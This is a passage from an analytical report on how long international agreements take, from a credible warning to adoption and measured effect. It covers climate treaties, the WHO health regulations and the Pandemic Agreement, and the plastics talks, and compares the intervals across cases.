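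The climate also has far more physical inertia than the ozone layer, because part of every release of carbon dioxide stays in the air for thousands of years. Cutting emissions slows warming, but warming stops only around the time net emissions reach zero. Every five years of emissions at today's rate release about 200 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide and raise peak warming by about 0.1°C. UNEP estimates that, in its most ambitious scenario, returning to 1.5°C by 2100 would require removing about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air, and it is unsure whether this can be done.

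### How much did the treaties change?

Every country that took part in all of Kyoto's first period met its target, though some did so by buying credits. This is weak evidence that the protocol reduced emissions. Russia, for example, only had to stay at its 1990 level, and its emissions had already fallen about a third below that because Soviet industry had collapsed.

In 2012 the economists Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr compared countries with and without Kyoto targets, and estimated that Kyoto reduced domestic emissions in the countries with targets by about 7 per cent. But the carbon footprint of what people in those countries consumed did not fall, because they imported more goods whose production caused emissions elsewhere. If that is right, much of the cut only moved emissions from one country to another.

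Researchers mostly assess the Paris Agreement by comparing warming projections from before and after 2015. UNEP's *The world is likely to exceed a key global warming target soon* (2025) puts the projection at the time of adoption at 3 to 3.5°C and credits the agreement with a fall of about one degree. Climate Analytics' *What has the Paris Agreement done for us?* gives a similar fall, from about 3.6 to 2.7°C. UNEP's claim relied on its 2025 projection of 2.3 to 2.5°C, which assumes that countries meet their pledges. With the 2026 figure of 2.6°C, the fall is only 0.4 to 0.9°C.

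These projections can also change for reasons other than new policy. UNEP's 2025 figure was 0.3°C lower than the year before, but a third of that drop came from a change in method, according to the University of Oxford's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025). The 2026 figure rose because the United States had left Paris and researchers had revised past emissions upwards, as a report co-author explains in NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026). The gap between countries' pledges and the cuts needed by 2035 is smaller than before because UNEP now measures it against a less ambitious scenario, as the climate scientist Rogelj (2026), who contributed to the report, points out.

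*Mitigation efforts to reduce carbon dioxide emissions and meet the Paris Agreement* (Jiang and colleagues, 2025) instead used a statistical model, based on records from 157 countries since 1960, to project population, income per person and *carbon intensity*, the amount of carbon dioxide emitted per dollar of output. It compared what the model would have predicted in 2015 with what it predicts now. Expected warming by 2100 had fallen by only 0.2°C, according to the Royal Statistical Society's *Did the Paris Climate Agreement work?* But the chance of 3°C or more had fallen from 26 to 9 per cent, and the chance of staying below 2°C had risen from 5 to 17 per cent, according to the University of Washington's *The Paris Agreement is working but not well enough* (2025).

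The estimates differ largely because they make different assumptions about what would have happened without the Paris Agreement. In 2015, Jiang and colleagues' model already projected that carbon intensity would keep falling, so it predicted roughly flat emissions, which left less improvement to attribute to the agreement.

It is even harder to show that the treaty caused the improvement. Jiang and colleagues found that carbon intensity fell faster in the nine years after Paris than in earlier decades, though economic growth outweighed the gain. *Reassessing the World's Climate Victories*, from the American think tank AEI, denies that climate policy has sped up the shift away from carbon at all. Even if Jiang and colleagues are right about the timing, much of the faster decline could be due to cheap solar power, since German subsidies and Chinese factories had been driving down the price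 of panels for years before 2015. Paris did give investors and governments a common direction, and that influence may be real even though it is hard to measure. It is reasonable to conclude that expected warming has fallen by between 0.2 and 0.9°C since 2015, and that the treaty's share of this fall is unknown.

### The six dates

As with ozone, the table uses the mandate for the framework convention. The interval from warning to treaty ends with Kyoto, although states have never adopted binding limits that cover all large emitters. The last row requires greenhouse gas levels in the air to fall, or at least stop rising, but carbon dioxide has risen from about 354 parts per million in 1990 to more than 420.

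| Date | Climate change | What filled the time before it |
|---|---|---|
| Credible warning | 1979 | Measuring carbon dioxide; building models to calculate its effect |
| Joint assessment | August 1990 | Further research; creating a body that governments would accept |
| Mandate to negotiate | December 1990 | Almost no delay |
| Adoption of binding limits | 11 December 1997, for industrial countries only | A convention without limits; disputes over who should cut |
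| Entry into force | 16 February 2005 | The double threshold; American refusal; waiting for Russia |
| First measured effect | Not reached by November 2026 | Expired limits, voluntary pledges, rising emissions elsewhere |

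## How long do binding health rules take, and how quickly do states act once an outbreak begins?

Greenhouse gases build up over decades, but a new virus can reach most countries within weeks. The time governments take to act under existing rules once an outbreak begins therefore matters, as well as the years they take to agree on binding rules. After COVID-19 appeared, states took more than five years to adopt a pandemic treaty, and in November 2026 they still could not sign it. Most governments waited about two months before taking strong measures against the virus, and that shorter delay probably caused far more deaths.

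In health, the nearest equivalents to binding limits are binding duties to report outbreaks, prepare for them and share medicines. Limits themselves fit poorly because pandemics are not government activities, unlike testing bombs or licensing power stations.

### Forty years of talks about cholera

In July 1851, twelve governments met in Paris for the first International Sanitary Conference. Cholera had swept through Europe twice in twenty years, and ports were detaining ships under quarantine rules that differed from one harbour to the next. Each government sent a doctor and a diplomat. After six months the delegates had drafted a convention, but hardly any state ratified it.

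The doctors disagreed about how cholera spread. Some believed people passed it on, while others blamed foul air, which quarantine could not stop. The English doctor John Snow had argued in 1849 that it spread through contaminated water, but few doctors accepted this, and Robert Koch did not identify the bacterium until 1883–84. Trade also influenced which theory a government preferred. Britain had the largest merchant fleet and lost the most from quarantine, and its delegates kept opposing quarantine after Koch's discovery.

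The seventh conference, in Venice in January 1892, produced the first convention to come into force. It dealt only with cholera, and mainly with ships passing through the Suez Canal. A convention agreed in Dresden in 1893 required states to tell each other about cholera outbreaks. For most of those forty years, diplomats could hardly have written good rules even if they had agreed, because they did not know what caused cholera.

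### Twelve years to replace a list of three diseases

The World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, took over this work after it was founded in 1948. Its constitution lets its governing body, the World Health Assembly, adopt regulations that bind every member state except those that object by a deadline. The assembly used this power in 1951 to merge the old conventions into one set of rules, now called the International Health Regulations.

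By the 1990s, the regulations required states to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever. They did not cover AIDS, or the Ebola virus that was killing people in Zaire when the assembly asked for a revision in May 1995. WHO first tried having states report groups of symptoms instead of named diseases, but this worked poorly in a trial. The revision then moved slowly until 2003, when a new respiratory disease, SARS, spread from China to more than two dozen countries and killed 774 people.

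The assembly adopted the revised regulations two years later, on 23 May 2005, and they entered into force on 15 June 2007, according to the Bahrain Ministry of Health's *International Health Regulations (2005)*. They cover any event that could spread disease across borders. A state must notify WHO within 24 hours of judging that an event may be an international emergency, and WHO can also follow up reports from the press and other unofficial sources. States must maintain laboratories, surveillance and trained staff, and report on their progress every year, as the American health research organisation KFF explains in *The International Health Regulations and the U.S.* Most states missed the original 2012 deadline for building these capacities.

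### The first weeks of 2020

On 30 December 2019, doctors in Wuhan, China, warned each other about a pneumonia that resembled SARS. The outbreak became public the next day. Police later reprimanded one of the doctors, the eye doctor Li Wenliang, for spreading rumours.

| Date | Event | Days since the first public report |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2019 | Wuhan's health authority announces 27 cases of unexplained pneumonia | 0 |
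| 11 January 2020 | Chinese scientists publish the virus's genome | 11 |
| 20 January | Chinese experts confirm that people infect each other | 20 |
| 23 January | China locks down Wuhan | 23 |
| 30 January | WHO declares an international emergency | 30 |
| 9–24 March | Italy, Spain, France, Britain and India impose national lockdowns | 69–84 |
| 11 March | WHO calls the outbreak a pandemic | 71 |

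The credible warning came on 20 January, when Zhong Nanshan, a lung specialist who led a Chinese government team, confirmed on television that the illness was spreading between people. The December alerts were not yet a credible warning because the illness was still unexplained, and as late as 14 January WHO relayed a statement from Chinese investigators that they had found no clear evidence of such spread. Some doctors in Wuhan had suspected it for weeks before Zhong's announcement, so the warning could have come sooner under a more open government.

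Under the 2005 regulations, WHO's director-general can declare a *public health emergency of international concern* after consulting a committee of experts. The committee met about COVID-19 on 22 and 23 January 2020 and was split on whether to recommend a declaration. It met again on 30 January and supported one, and the director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared the emergency the same day. By then, fewer than 100 people had tested positive outside China, in 18 countries.

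Many governments restricted travel from China, but most took no strong measures at home until March, when their own hospitals were filling up. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which WHO set up at its members' request, examined this period in *COVID-19: Make it the Last Pandemic* (2021). The panel thought WHO could have declared the emergency by 22 January, and called February 2020 a lost month in which many more countries could have contained the virus.

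### What a month costs

In the first weeks of an outbreak, each infected person infects several others, so the number of cases doubles at a fairly steady rate. If it doubles every *d* days, the number after *t* days is:

N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t ÷ d)

N₀ is the number at the start. Early estimates for COVID-19 in places without controls were mostly around three to five days per doubling.

| Doubling time | Growth in one week | Growth in 30 days | 100 cases become |
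|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 5.0 times | 1,024 times | 102,400 |
| 4 days | 3.4 times | 181 times | about 18,100 |
| 5 days | 2.6 times | 64 times | 6,400 |

Confirmed cases outside China rose from just under 100 on 30 January to about 6,000 on 29 February, close to the growth in the slowest row of the table. Countries tested few people, so confirmed cases were far below actual infections on both dates.

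Responding to an outbreak becomes harder as the number of cases grows. A health department can trace the contacts of 100 infected people, but not of 100,000. In February 2020 many countries could still have used testing and isolation, but by late March they had little left to try except closing schools and businesses and telling people to stay at home.

The formula stops working once people change their behaviour or become immune, so it overstates the effect of a delay later in an outbreak. Britain's Covid-19 inquiry estimated in 2025 that a lockdown one week earlier would have reduced deaths in England's first wave by 48 per cent, or about 23,000. This is less than the table implies, partly because many people had already begun to stay at home that week. The estimate comes from a model, and some researchers think more of the reduction would have come from voluntary caution, with or without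 a lockdown.

### Why did the declaration change so little?

The emergency power saved a lot of time because WHO could raise the alarm without negotiating a treaty or winning a vote. It did so ten days after the credible warning. But the declaration only allowed WHO to issue recommendations, which the regulations do not oblige anyone to follow.

Many governments did not follow WHO's advice. WHO asked all countries to prepare to find and isolate cases, but many barely prepared. It also advised against restricting travel, but from 2 February the United States barred most foreign visitors who had recently been in China, and dozens of other countries introduced their own restrictions.

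Past experience gave governments some reason to wait. WHO had declared five such emergencies since 2009, and most had required little from rich countries. The first was for a swine flu that turned out milder than WHO had feared, and critics accused the agency of exaggerating. The regulations also had only one level of alarm, so WHO could not formally signal that this emergency was much worse than the previous ones.

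The richest countries acted late despite having laboratories and money. In October 2019, the Global Health Security Index ranked the United States first and Britain second in the world for preparedness. South Korea, Singapore and Vietnam acted much faster, with the same legal duties and after the same declaration. All three had been through SARS or MERS, a related disease that killed 38 people in South Korea in 2015. Recent experience of a similar outbreak seems to have mattered more than the law, though these countries differ in many other ways too.

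### Amending the old rules

Two years into COVID-19, governments began writing a new treaty and revising the 2005 International Health Regulations at the same time. The United States and forty other states proposed changes to the regulations more than two years before the World Health Assembly adopted any, according to *The United States Endorses Amendments to the International Health Regulations* (2024). The negotiations nearly collapsed before the assembly adopted the amendments on 1 June 2024, the last day of its session.

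WHO formally notified governments of the amendments on 19 September 2024, and they then had ten months to object, according to a UK minister's written answer to Parliament. For states that did not object by 19 July 2025, the amendments entered into force on 19 September 2025, less than sixteen months after adoption. South Centre (2025), a research body for developing countries, contrasts this procedure with the new pandemic treaty, which each state must ratify. In 2022, governments had cut the time to object from eighteen months to ten.

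An opt-out procedure brings rules into force faster for states that are willing or indifferent, but it cannot bind a state that objects. The United States endorsed the amendments in 2024 but rejected them after a change of government (Aboulenein, 2025, *US rejects WHO pandemic changes to global health rules*). A few other states also rejected them.

The amendments mainly add a higher level of alarm, the *pandemic emergency*. It applies when a communicable disease is spreading widely, overwhelming health systems and disrupting societies, or is at high risk of doing so. Each state must also name a national authority to carry out the regulations. These changes may prevent some confusion about how serious an outbreak is, but WHO's recommendations are still only advice, so a government could legally delay action for another month.

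### An agreement that nobody can sign

A special session of the World Health Assembly authorised negotiations on a new treaty on 1 December 2021. Negotiators were supposed to finish by May 2024 but had not reached consensus, according to the draft WHO presented that month. They agreed on the text on 16 April 2025 (WHO, 2025). A committee approved it by 124 votes to none, with eleven abstentions, and the full assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May.

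Many of its duties are soft. During a pandemic, for example, governments must "consider" setting aside part of the medicines they buy for poorer countries. The text published by WHO (2025) also states that the organisation has no power to order lockdowns or vaccinations. The firmest commitments concern a *pathogen access and benefit-sharing system*, which obliges two groups to give something up:

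1. Countries would quickly share samples of dangerous pathogens and their genetic sequences.
2. Manufacturers that take part would sign binding contracts with WHO. In a pandemic emergency, WHO would aim to receive 20 per cent of their vaccines, medicines and tests as they produced them. At least half of that share would be a donation, and the rest would be available at affordable prices.

COVID-19 showed why some countries want fast access to pathogen data and others want a share of the resulting vaccines. Scientists began designing vaccines as soon as they had the virus's genome, and the first volunteer in an American trial was injected on 16 March 2020, before most of the world had locked down. When vaccines went on sale, rich countries bought enough to cover their populations several times over, while many poor countries waited. The idea of trading samples for vaccines is older than COVID-19.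 Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples around the start of 2007 because it expected that it couldn't afford the resulting vaccines, and in 2011 governments agreed on a sharing system that covered only influenza.

The Pandemic Agreement establishes the new system only in principle and leaves the details to an annex. The agreement opens for signature only after the assembly adopts that annex, so no state can ratify it yet. Governments had enough votes to adopt the agreement in 2025 only because they postponed the most contentious details, according to *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'*, a report by the American broadcaster NPR, published by KBIA. The headline wrongly says the treaty has been signed.

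The ozone and climate negotiators let states sign a framework convention before any limits existed, but the pandemic negotiators decided that their treaty could not proceed without its annex. This protects developing countries, because wealthy states might otherwise join the treaty and lose interest in the annex, but it also delays everything else in the treaty. *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises ‘Ideological Polarisation’* (Cullinan, 2026) quotes Américo Zampetti, a European Union negotiator, complaining that the whole agreement is "kept hostage" by the annex.

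### The dispute over the annex

Wealthy countries have accepted the 20 per cent share, but they still disagree with developing countries over what a company must promise before it can see the data.

The African countries want the country or region that supplies pathogen samples and data to keep control of them. A manufacturer would have to accept the supplier's terms and sign a benefit-sharing contract with WHO before getting access. In December 2025, more than eighty developing countries submitted draft contracts for this arrangement. They also want companies to pay a subscription, share technology and license their products to other manufacturers. *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that nearly every regional group that spoke at the opening of the September 2026 round supported standard contracts.

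The European Union prefers open databases and several routes of access, and opposes making such contracts the basis of the system. It argues mainly that registration and contracts would slow down researchers, who combine a virus's sequence with many other kinds of data, just when a new disease is spreading. At the assembly in May 2026, the EU also argued that companies would take part only if the system encouraged research, according to Health Policy Watch's *Member States Support Extending Talks on Pandemic Agreement Annex, Propose New ‘Method’*.

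James Love of Knowledge Ecology International, an American campaign group, has proposed a compromise in which scientists and companies could use the data freely, but a company would have to accept benefit-sharing terms before selling a resulting product. Sangeeta Shashikant of the Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries, objects that these countries would lose their bargaining power, because a company that already had the data and a finished vaccine could refuse the terms. Both concerns are justified, since conditions on data slow research and promises are easier to obtain before a crisis than during one.

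Smaller disagreements take up time too. In the September round, negotiators argued over whether the definition of a dangerous pathogen should say "including" or "comprised of" before a list, according to *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, an account for the Third World Network (Ramakrishnan, 2026). The choice decides whether the system could later cover pathogens outside the list. Many developed countries want states to notify WHO within 24 hours of identifying such a pathogen. Others reply that scientists may find one in a remote animal population where it threatens nobody, so governments should assess the risk first.

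### From May 2026 to May 2027

Negotiators began work on the annex in July 2025 and had until May 2026 to finish. In March, at what was supposed to be the last round, the African countries rejected the chairs' new draft because they had not had time to consult their governments. They insisted on returning to the February text, according to Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Talks Get Five More Negotiating Days*. The negotiators met for extra days in the spring but agreed on 1 May that they still needed more time, as WHO (2026) announced. The assembly then extended the talks for up to a year.

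Countries still held their old positions when the ninth round opened on 2 November 2026. Algeria, speaking for the African countries, again called access and benefit-sharing "two inseparable pillars" (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). The round ended on 13 November without a finished annex. The chairs reported significant progress on both access and benefit-sharing and planned three more rounds for January, February and March (Boursorama, *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies*). Governments reaffirmed the new target of the May 2027 assembly (WHO, 2026, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*).

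Even if they meet it, the Pandemic Agreement will enter into force only thirty days after its sixtieth ratification. If states ratified it as fast as the Paris Agreement, which took eleven months, it would take effect in spring 2028, more than eight years after the outbreak in Wuhan. The assembly has only urged governments to follow the agreement's provisions voluntarily if a new pandemic emergency begins before then.

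The United States is taking no part in these negotiations. It left WHO in January 2026, according to Medicines Law & Policy's *World Health Organization Members ask for more time*, a year after President Trump ordered the withdrawal. It has been making separate deals in which individual countries supply pathogen data in return for health aid. Suerie Moon, a global health researcher in Geneva, fears that these deals will undermine the shared system before it is set up. A country that already has a deal with the United States may see less reason to hold out for a global agreement or to comply with it.

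### The six dates

COVID-19 led to two sets of new rules. Counting from the warning in 2020, the amended regulations took four years and four months, and the Pandemic Agreement took a year longer. Scientists had warned of a pandemic like this long before 2020, and counting from SARS in 2003 would add almost seventeen years to each figure.

| Date | COVID-19 | What filled the time before it |
|---|---|---|
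| Credible warning | 20 January 2020 | Identifying the virus; official secrecy in China |
| Joint assessment | 30 January 2020 | A split expert committee |
| Mandate to negotiate | 1 December 2021 | Fighting the pandemic; reviewing what had gone wrong |
| Adoption of binding duties | 1 June 2024 (amended regulations); 20 May 2025 (Pandemic Agreement) | Disputes over money, vaccines and technology |
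| Entry into force | 19 September 2025 (amended regulations); the agreement is not yet open for signature | A fixed period for objections; the unfinished annex |
| First measured effect | None by November 2026 | Too little experience with the amended regulations |

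## What do the intervals show when set side by side?

In the five cases, states took five to eighteen years to get from a credible warning to a binding agreement, with a median of about thirteen years. The table gives the six dates for each case and the intervals in years, up to the end of November 2026.

| | Nuclear tests | Acid rain | Ozone layer | Climate change | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
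| Credible warning | March 1954 | October 1967 | June 1974 | 1979 | January 2020 |
| Joint assessment | 1958 | 1977 | 1986 | August 1990 | January 2020 |
| Mandate to negotiate | October 1958 | November 1979 | May 1981 | December 1990 | December 2021 |
| Adoption | July 1963 | July 1985 | September 1987 | December 1997 | May 2025 |
| Entry into force | October 1963 | September 1987 | January 1989 | February 2005 | Not yet |
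| First measured effect | 1964 | 1990–2010 | About 1994 | Not reached | None yet |
| **Warning to adoption** | 9.4 | 17.7 | 13.2 | About 18 | 5.3 |
| **Adoption to entry into force** | 0.2 | 2.2 | 1.3 | 7.2 | 1.5 so far |
| **Adoption to first effect** | About 1 | 5 to 25 | About 7 | Almost 29 so far | 1.5 so far |

COVID-19 fits the comparison least well, because the Pandemic Agreement contains duties rather than limits and no state can sign it yet. Using the amended health regulations instead would shorten the COVID-19 interval to 4.4 years and would not change the median. The median of the other four cases is about 15.5 years.

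### Moving the starting point

Each case has an earlier warning that could arguably count as the start. For ozone, *From Montreal to Kyoto* (Reisinger, 2002) dates the first warning to a 1970 paper by the chemist Paul Crutzen, four years before Molina and Rowland wrote about CFCs. People who think governments should act only after accepting the science would start counting later, from the joint assessment or the mandate.

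| Years to adoption, counted from | Nuclear tests | Acid rain | Ozone layer | Climate change | COVID-19 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An earlier warning | 16 (from 1947) | 30 (from 1955) | 17 (from 1970) | 32 (from 1965) | 22 (from 2003) | 22 |
| The credible warning | 9.4 | 17.7 | 13.2 | 18 | 5.3 | 13 |
| The joint assessment | 5 | 8 | 1 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| The mandate | 4.7 | 5.7 | 6.3 | 7.0 | 3.5 | 6 |

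The median interval therefore ranges from 5 to 22 years depending on the starting point chosen, and the order of the cases changes too. COVID-19 is the fastest case if counted from January 2020, but slower than nuclear tests and ozone if counted from SARS.

The figures in the last row are much closer together than those in the other rows. The slowest case took more than three times as long as the fastest when measured from the credible warning, but only twice as long when measured from the mandate. Most of the difference between the cases arose before governments agreed to negotiate.

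### After adoption

The test ban entered into force 77 days after its adoption, and the Kyoto Protocol after more than seven years. The Pandemic Agreement is not yet in force. Even if governments finish its annex on time, it is very unlikely to take effect before mid-2027, about 2.1 years after adoption, so the median will be about two years however long the agreement takes.

The typical time from adoption to a measured effect is harder to estimate, because two cases have no measured effect yet and the date for acid rain is uncertain by two decades. Depending on how those cases turn out, the median could be anywhere from 5 to 25 years.

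The four older cases rank in roughly the same order on all three intervals, with nuclear tests quickest, followed by ozone, acid rain and climate. But the length of one interval is a poor predictor of the length of another. Acid rain and climate took about equally long to reach binding limits, yet the Kyoto Protocol then took over three times as long as the Helsinki Protocol to enter into force. The Pandemic Agreement was the fastest to reach adoption, but it has already gone longer without entering into force than the test ban or the Montreal Protocol did.

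The order changes again when the problems are ranked by recovery time, because physical systems respond slowly. Governments agreed to limit ozone-depleting chemicals faster than they agreed to limit acid rain, but the Antarctic ozone layer will take about 79 years from the treaty to return to its 1980 level.

### What five chosen cases leave out

All five cases ended in an agreement. Leaving out warnings that have not led to one makes governments look faster than they are. Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned in 1945 that careless use would breed resistant bacteria. More than eighty years later, no global treaty limits the use of antibiotics, so the table cannot include a warning-to-treaty interval for that case.

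Other omissions make governments look slower than they are. In 2003, health authorities contained SARS within four months of WHO's global alert by isolating patients and tracing their contacts, without a new treaty. Even among the five cases, some of the most useful steps came before any treaty, such as the 1958 pause in nuclear testing and the American ban on CFC spray cans.

The table also omits some very fast treaties. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, states took only five months to adopt a convention that obliges them to report nuclear accidents. The convention sets no limits, but neither does the Pandemic Agreement, which the table includes. The table therefore doesn't establish that a binding agreement takes at least five years.

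It isn't clear which bias is larger, and the answer partly depends on the question being asked. An estimate of how long states take to write binding limits can leave out SARS, but it should include every danger for which they have written none. SARS has to be included as well if the question is how long the world takes to control a danger.

The five cases also influenced one another, so they provide less information than five independent cases would. Climate negotiators copied the framework convention from the ozone talks, and Sweden's early argument about acid rain relied on evidence from nuclear fallout.

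### Plastics, an unfinished case

In March 2022 the UN Environment Assembly, the successor to UNEP's Governing Council, mandated negotiations on a binding treaty on plastic pollution, covering plastic from production to disposal. The negotiations were supposed to take two years, according to CNA's *Plastic treaty talks chair sees deal possible in March* (2026). EIN Presswire's *Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee on Plastic Pollution* lists four sessions, in Uruguay, France, Kenya and Canada, before the planned final session in Busan, South Korea, at the end of 2024. That session ended without a treaty, and so did its continuation in Geneva in August 2025. The chair then resigned, and governments met for a single day in February 2026 to elect officers.

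The main dispute is whether the treaty should limit plastic production or deal mostly with waste. Countries also disagree about hazardous chemicals, money, and whether to have binding global rules or voluntary national measures, as The New Indian Express' *UN Plastics treaty talks regain momentum* explains. Swissinfo's *El jefe negociador chileno confía en que el tratado global de plásticos* attributes much of the deadlock to pressure from oil-producing countries, since most plastic comes from oil and gas.

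The new chair, the Chilean diplomat Julio Cordano, admitted in June 2026 that the negotiators had no single text to work from. In August he issued an informal "Aid to Negotiations". It put a statement that current levels of plastic production are unsustainable in brackets, which mark wording that governments have not agreed. Amy Youngman of the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, told Packaging Insights that negotiators had weakened, bracketed or removed every provision on the scale of production (*New UN Global Plastics Treaty document omits accountability mechanisms, NGO warns*).

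Heads of delegation met informally in Nairobi in the summer and in Bangkok in September. The Bangkok meeting was meant to guide the next version of Cordano's document (Anews, 2026, *Bangkok talks seek to bridge divisions over global plastics treaty*). At the end of November there was still no agreement, and the next formal round was due in March 2027 (Jendrischik, 2026, *Plastikabkommen*). Cordano thinks governments could adopt a treaty then. He would prefer consensus, which would let a few determined opponents block the treaty again.

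These talks have not yet taken unusually long, though people often describe them as stalled. By late November 2026, about four years and nine months had passed since the mandate, almost exactly as long as the test-ban negotiations took. If governments adopt a treaty in March 2027, the talks will have been shorter than those on acid rain, ozone or climate. But the table above includes only negotiations that eventually succeeded, and a failed negotiation can look like a slow one for years.

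Statisticians call an unfinished case *censored*. Its final length is unknown but must be at least the time that has already passed, so it can still contribute to a median. The biologists Edward Carpenter and Kenneth Smith reported plastic particles floating in the Sargasso Sea in 1972. If that was the credible warning, the plastics interval is already more than 54 years. Adding plastics and mercury to the five cases would raise the median from 13 to almost 18 years. The median would be the same for any plastics warning dated before 2009.

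### Is adoption the right finish line?

A treaty's adoption has a precise date that is the same for every country, which makes it convenient for comparing cases. But adoption alone protects nobody. In 2002 Reisinger expected ozone depletion to peak about thirty years after scientists discovered the risk, well over a decade after governments adopted the Montreal Protocol. The speed of adoption also matters little if most treaties never reduce the danger they address.

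Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, tested whether treaties work by collecting every statistical study they could find of treaties among more than two countries. They searched 24,096 records and found 224 relevant studies, of which 82 gave enough detail to combine. These studies contained 199 estimates of the effects of 53 treaties. The outcomes ranged from trade to torture, so the researchers converted each result to a common scale, the *Z-statistic*:

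z = estimated effect ÷ standard error

The standard error measures how uncertain the estimate is. A z value above about 2 means the result would be unlikely if the treaty had no effect.

Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security had no measurable effect overall, and some may have done harm. Countries that joined the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, for example, had more child labour afterwards. Poirier and Hoffman suggest in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for diplomatic credit because they face few consequences for breaking them.

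The researchers also compared four ways of holding governments to their promises. Transparency rules, oversight bodies and complaint procedures made no visible difference. Outside trade and finance, the only one that made a difference was *enforcement*, where a court, committee or other authority can impose a penalty such as a fine or expulsion. Poirier and Hoffman conclude that new treaties without enforcement are unlikely to be worth the effort unless they deal with trade or finance.

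That advice depends on very few treaties. According to Down To Earth's *More harm than good*, nine of the 20 trade and finance treaties had enforcement mechanisms, as did two of the five environmental treaties and none of the other 28. All the evidence that enforcement helps outside trade therefore comes from two environmental treaties, which may have worked for other reasons. The studies could not show what enforcement would do for a human rights or security treaty, because none of those treaties had it. Poirier told Nautilus for *Do International Treaties Work?* that trade treaties worked with or without enforcement. The 2025 commentary *Adoption of pandemic treaty is historic* also cites research in which softer methods secured compliance.

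There are further reasons to be cautious about the main result:

- A treaty without a measurable effect may still have worked. Poirier and Hoffman accept that researchers have studied some treaties too little to tell, and Hoffman and colleagues warn that the effects vary too much for a single average to be informative.
- The Z-statistic rises with the amount of data as well as with the size of the effect. Trade researchers have figures for thousands of pairs of countries every year, so even a small effect can stand out clearly.
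- Most such studies compare countries inside and outside a treaty. This works badly for a shared danger, because the test ban reduced fallout in countries that never joined it. It is impossible for today's Montreal Protocol, which has no outsiders left.
- Some benefits are legal. Uruguay relied on the WHO tobacco treaty when it defended its tobacco rules before an international tribunal, according to *The WHO FCTC’s lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health*, and a study of smoking rates could easily miss this.

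The review is therefore weak evidence against the test ban or the Montreal Protocol, where scientists measured the fallout and the chlorine directly. It is more relevant to agreements like Kyoto, one of the environmental treaties it covered, and to the Pandemic Agreement, whose monitoring is mostly voluntary. It is a good reason to doubt that a treaty has worked until someone has measured a result.

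In the review, studies that counted from a treaty's signing found the largest effects, those that counted from ratification found much smaller ones, and those that counted from entry into force found none, as Hoffman writes in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. Poirier suggests that the negotiations themselves change what governments do, because officials, campaigners and journalists are paying attention then. Isaksen's results for acid rain fit this, since the emission cuts came before the Helsinki Protocol existed.

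If Poirier is right, adoption may be too late an endpoint for measuring these intervals, since some of a treaty's benefit arrives before the text is final. But, as with the Helsinki Protocol, governments may have signed treaties they were already prepared to follow, in which case adopting them sooner would have changed little.

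## Which stages take the time, and what has shortened them?

In most of the five cases, negotiating the limits took only a small part of the delay. Before the talks, governments had to accept the science and agree to negotiate. Afterwards they had to ratify the text, phase in the limits and wait for the air, soil or water to recover. The table shows how many years the talks, the wait before them and the phase-in after them took.

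| | Nuclear tests | Acid rain | Ozone layer | Climate change | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credible warning to mandate | 4.7 | 12.1 | 6.9 | About 11 | 1.9 |
| Talks on the text with the limits or duties | 4.7 | About 2 | 0.8 | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| Adoption to the deadline for the cuts | 0.2 | 8 | 11 | 10 to 15 | No cuts |

The middle row leaves out the earlier talks on framework conventions. With those included, the ozone and climate talks each took about four years. The phase-in periods were long because the treaties gave industry time to replace its equipment. Governments can shorten these periods later, as they did when they brought the CFC phase-out forward to 1996.

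One set of formal talks usually takes one to four years. Knowledge Ecology International (KEI), an American campaign group, listed sixteen international texts, mostly on copyright, patents and medicines. Negotiators finished all of them in under four years, and nine of them in under two. KEI had a reason to make treaties look quick, because it wanted a treaty on copyright exceptions for people with disabilities and the US government was arguing that one would take too long. The list also includes only successful talks.

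The later history of that copyright treaty fits the same pattern. An expert working for two UN agencies first proposed it in 1985. Governments did not start on a text until 24 years later, in May 2009, when Brazil, Ecuador and Paraguay submitted a draft. Four years after that, in June 2013, governments met in Marrakesh and adopted a treaty for blind and visually impaired readers.

### Why the mandate takes so long

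Doubts about the science explain only part of the delay before governments agree to negotiate. They agreed to negotiate on climate four months after a joint scientific assessment of the problem, but took seven years after the equivalent assessment for mercury. On ozone, they started negotiating before there was a joint assessment.

Kummer Peiry lists other obstacles: opposition from a powerful group of states, high costs, and damage that occurs mostly in less powerful countries. Such obstacles prevented global treaty talks on forests and on marine pollution from land from ever starting, and governments adopted voluntary guidelines instead. The political scientist Pamela Chasek found a long prelude in environmental diplomacy too. Her *Earth Negotiations* (2001) compares eleven negotiations and divides the process into six phases. In the first two, before delegates state their opening positions,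 an event or discovery draws attention to a problem and governments define it.

Research on trade talks suggests that serious disagreement delays the start of negotiations more than it slows them down. *Seal the Deal?* (Lechner and Wüthrich, 2016) studied 198 trade negotiations since 1990 and measured how much the countries' earlier trade agreements differed. Countries with very different agreements were less likely to open talks with each other, but once talks had started, the difference did not make them longer. If environmental treaties work in the same way, the worst disagreements keep governments from negotiating at all, and the talks that do take place make agreement look easier than it is.

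A quick mandate can postpone the argument until negotiations begin. Within two years of the warning, governments agreed to negotiate a pandemic treaty, but they then spent more than two years on the text and still have not finished the annex. The plastics talks also began with a broad mandate that left the central dispute, over production, unresolved.

### What slows the bargaining

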